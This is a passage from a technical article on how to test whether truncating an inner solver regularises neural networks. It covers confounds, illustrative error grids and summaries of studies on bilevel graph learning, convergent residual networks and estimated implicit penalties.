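| More weight updates for the same compute | No gain at an equal number of updates | Match updates as well as compute |
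| Underfitting | Higher training loss, and no gain over a full-solver network that ends training earlier | Compare at equal training loss |
| Weights adapted to N | Each network does best at M = N, on training data too | Train a separate network for every N |
| Warm-start memory | No gain after retraining from scratch | Reset the inner state before each outer update |
| Step sizes tuned for one N | The best N changes with the step size | Tune step sizes separately for every N |
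| A misleading residual | The "finished" state changes in a much longer run, or is the same as the starting state | Compare with a much longer run and with no run at all |

Truncating inference often weakens the gradient, so the truncated network learns more slowly. If the full-solver network overfits, the truncated one may get a better test score after the same number of updates because it is still near its best point, while the full-solver network has passed its own. Stopping the full-solver network's training earlier would then give the same benefit.

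In the inner problem, the solver's progress in shallow directions depends on the number of iterations, N, multiplied by the step size, so the results of a test that varies only N depend on the step size used. In the outer problem, a learning rate chosen for exact gradients can be far too small for truncated ones.

Comparisons can mislead researchers when one method has been tuned more than the other. Many researchers believed that networks generalise well because training on small data batches adds noise. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed that noise by training an image classifier on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at once. With default settings, which came from years of tuning for small batches, the classifier neither fitted the data nor generalised well. With more training steps, gradient clipping and an explicit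 penalty, it reached 95.7% accuracy, about the same as with small batches.

### A grid of N against M

The core of a better design is a grid. The experimenter trains several networks for each N, with step sizes tuned for that N, and then runs every network with every M. In the invented example below, each cell gives the error on training images and then on test images, in per cent.

| Steps in training | M = 5 | M = 10 | M = 20 | M = 40 |
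|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 5 | 9 / 14 | 10 / 15 | 12 / 17 | 13 / 18 |
| N = 10 | 15 / 20 | 5 / 11 | 6 / 12 | 7 / 13 |
| N = 20 | 28 / 32 | 9 / 16 | 3 / 12 | 3 / 12 |
| N = 40 | 45 / 47 | 20 / 25 | 4 / 14 | 2 / 13 |

In the row for N = 10, test error rises from 11% to 13% as the solver gets closer to convergence. Training error rises too, so the weights have probably adapted to ten steps, and the rise in test error isn't good evidence that stopping early regularises the network. The N = 40 network's weights have probably adapted to forty steps in the same way, so its test error of 25% at ten steps isn't evidence against regularisation.

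The useful comparison is along the diagonal, where M = N. As N falls from 40 to 10, training error rises from 2% to 5% and test error falls from 13% to 11%, which is the pattern we would expect if truncation regularises. At N = 5 both errors are higher, so five steps are too few.

Slower training could produce the same diagonal, so the experimenter needs further comparisons between N = 10 and N = 40. The next table, also invented, shows the results these comparisons might give under three explanations. Gains are reductions in test error from using N = 10, in percentage points.

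| Comparison | Truncation regularises | It only slows training | It only makes training easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error, N = 10 and N = 40 | 5% and 2% | 5% and 2% | 1% and 2% |
| Gain after equal updates | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gain at equal training error | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain with 20% of training labels wrong | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Gain with ten times the data | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Gain with a tuned penalty on both networks | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

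Training with wrong labels and with different amounts of data helps to separate regularisation from easier training, since a regulariser helps most when data are noisy or scarce. These changes can't separate regularisation from slower training, which also limits overfitting. To do that, the experimenter saves the N = 40 network throughout training and tests the version whose training error was 5%. A truncated solver that does no better than this version may still lower test error, but ending training early would have the same effect.

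An experiment can also compare truncation directly with an explicit penalty. If the N = 40 network reaches 11% test error with a tuned penalty, truncation saves compute but isn't a better regulariser. The penalty has to be of a suitable kind, which theory can sometimes identify. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that small-batch training approximately follows a modified loss, which also penalises the size of the gradient on each batch. The effect is weak at small learning rates, where they found that adding the penalty explicitly could raise test accuracy.

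Random step counts need another control, because they change the average loss and also add noise to each update. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) separated the same two effects in dropout by averaging the loss over k random dropout patterns before each update. This divides the variance from dropout by k and leaves the average loss unchanged. The paper found that both effects regularise. Averaging the loss over several random step counts per batch would separate the two effects in the same way.

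### Freezing the graph

In *Bilevel Graph Structure Learning, Revisited*, Kim and Jang (2026) examined which part of a nested method improves its forecasts. The method learns a graph, such as the links between traffic sensors, together with a network that uses the graph to make forecasts. For each training batch, an inner loop takes ten steps on the network's weights, and then one outer step adjusts the graph using validation data. Researchers usually credit the learned graph with the improvement. To test this, Kim and Jang kept the ten inner steps but froze the graph at its starting value. The table gives the mean absolute error of their traffic-flow forecasts on test data.

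| Dataset | One step per batch | Ten steps, frozen graph | Ten steps, learned graph | Share of the gain with a frozen graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeMS04 | 20.93 | 20.01 | 19.75 | 78% |
| PeMS07 | 22.28 | 20.84 | 20.85 | 101% |
| PeMS08 | 15.62 | 15.15 | 15.03 | 81% |

Most of the gain therefore came from the inner steps. Kim and Jang attribute this gain to the gradient penalty described by Smith and colleagues, but extra training is a simpler explanation. All ten steps use the same batch, so the frozen version gets no extra data but makes ten times as many weight updates. When Kim and Jang trained the one-step version on PeMS04 for 1,000 epochs instead of 100, its error fell to 20.19, closing 80% of the gap.

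In the ten-step runs, training and validation error both fell faster, whereas a regulariser usually raises training error. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the forecasts slightly worse even at its best setting, so overfitting was probably not the main problem.

Kim and Jang interpret the 1,000-epoch result differently, arguing that the implicit penalty builds up with every update. Both explanations predict a lower test error after more updates, and a comparison at equal training error would help to distinguish them. In either case, these results don't favour short inner loops. With the graph frozen, error fell from 20.93 with one inner step to 20.20 with three and 20.01 with ten. It was 20.12 with 20 steps, but that figure varied much more between runs.

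Kim and Jang also tested whether learning the graph helps more when the original graph is worse. They randomly rewired links in Cora, a set of research papers connected by citations. Learning the graph added 0.6 points of accuracy when 10% of the links were rewired and 5.4 points when 75% were. This is good evidence that the method repairs bad graphs. Adding increasing numbers of wrong labels would test the effect of truncating inference in a similar way.

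The study ran its 1,000-epoch control on only one dataset. On Cora and a second citation dataset, the frozen graph accounted for 37% and 44% of the gain, but the one-step baselines there were smaller networks with a different normalisation, so these shares partly reflect architecture. On two datasets of traffic speeds, ten steps with a frozen graph did not improve the forecasts.

### Forcing a network to converge

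In *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024) directly changed convergence in residual networks for image classification and measured the effect on accuracy. The blocks in these networks have different weights, and nothing makes the state converge.

They changed training in two ways. First, they updated each block with a mixture of its own gradient and the average gradient of its neighbours in the same stage. If the update uses only the average, all the blocks in a stage keep the same weights, so the stage becomes a loop. Second, they capped how strongly each block's correction can respond to a change in the state at 0.95.

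Lippl and colleagues then checked that these changes had worked. They read out an answer after every block, removed single blocks, and repeated the last block of each stage up to 16 extra times. Ordinary networks got much worse with the extra repetitions, while networks with the 0.95 limit hardly changed.

Convergence did not improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the limit raised the error at every width and every degree of weight sharing, except in one fully shared network, where it made no difference. Without the limit, more weight sharing also raised the error, both on CIFAR-10 and on images of overlapping digits.

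Across all the networks without the limit, those closer to convergence made fewer errors, but they also tended to be wider, and wider networks were more accurate. Among networks with the same number of parameters, there was no clear relationship between convergence and error. The overall correlation alone would have suggested the opposite of the experiment's result. Studies that compare residuals across different models could have the same problem.

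The limit also restricts what each block can compute, so the convergent networks may have had higher error because they underfitted. Their higher error therefore doesn't show that unfinished inference regularises. Every network ran all its blocks, so the experiment did not test stopping a solver early. Lippl and colleagues tested the limit only on CIFAR-10, and they caution that iteration may matter more in tasks that require combining information from distant parts of an image.

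### Estimating the implied penalty

The penalty-estimation method in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* works by matching gradients. If the trained weights minimise the training loss plus a penalty, the gradients of the two must cancel:

gradient of the penalty = −gradient of the loss.

The researchers can compute the right-hand side from the network and its data. They choose a family of penalties and fit its coefficients by least squares.

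For example, suppose the loss is ½(w − 10)² and training stops at w = 8, where the gradient is −2. A ridge penalty ½αw² has gradient 8α at that point, which cancels the −2 when α = 0.25, so minimising the penalised loss gives w = 8. But the penalty 2|w| also gives w = 8, so we can't tell from one run which penalty is right.

Further runs can narrow down which penalty early stopping implies. In a regression with ten weights, the penalty has 55 coefficients, but each run gives only ten equations. Combining runs with the same inputs but different targets recovered the full penalty. This takes a lot of computation for large networks.

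They also tested whether a fitted penalty could replace dropout in ten MNIST classifiers. They retrained each network from the same initial weights, with its own fitted ridge penalty instead of dropout. Median test accuracy was 98.35% with dropout, 97.86% with neither, and 97.85% with the penalty. The ridge penalty was probably the wrong kind, since it had explained little of the loss gradient. All the networks classified every training image correctly, so dropout's advantage of half a percentage point did not come from a difference in training accuracy. An experiment on truncation would need to find a similar advantage at equal training accuracy.

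A gradient left over at the end of training may reflect unfinished optimisation as well as regularisation. With a truncated solver, it may also reflect weights that have adapted to the number of iterations, N. In the scalar layer trained with N = 5, θ is 2.44, and the loss for a converged solver has a gradient of 144 there. The ridge penalty that cancels this gradient has α = −59. Retraining with a converged solver and this penalty gives θ = 2.44 again, but the negative penalty favours large weights, and the retrained layer outputs 24.4 instead of 10. An experimenter who replaces truncation with a fitted penalty therefore has to check that the new network reproduces the low test error as well as the weights.
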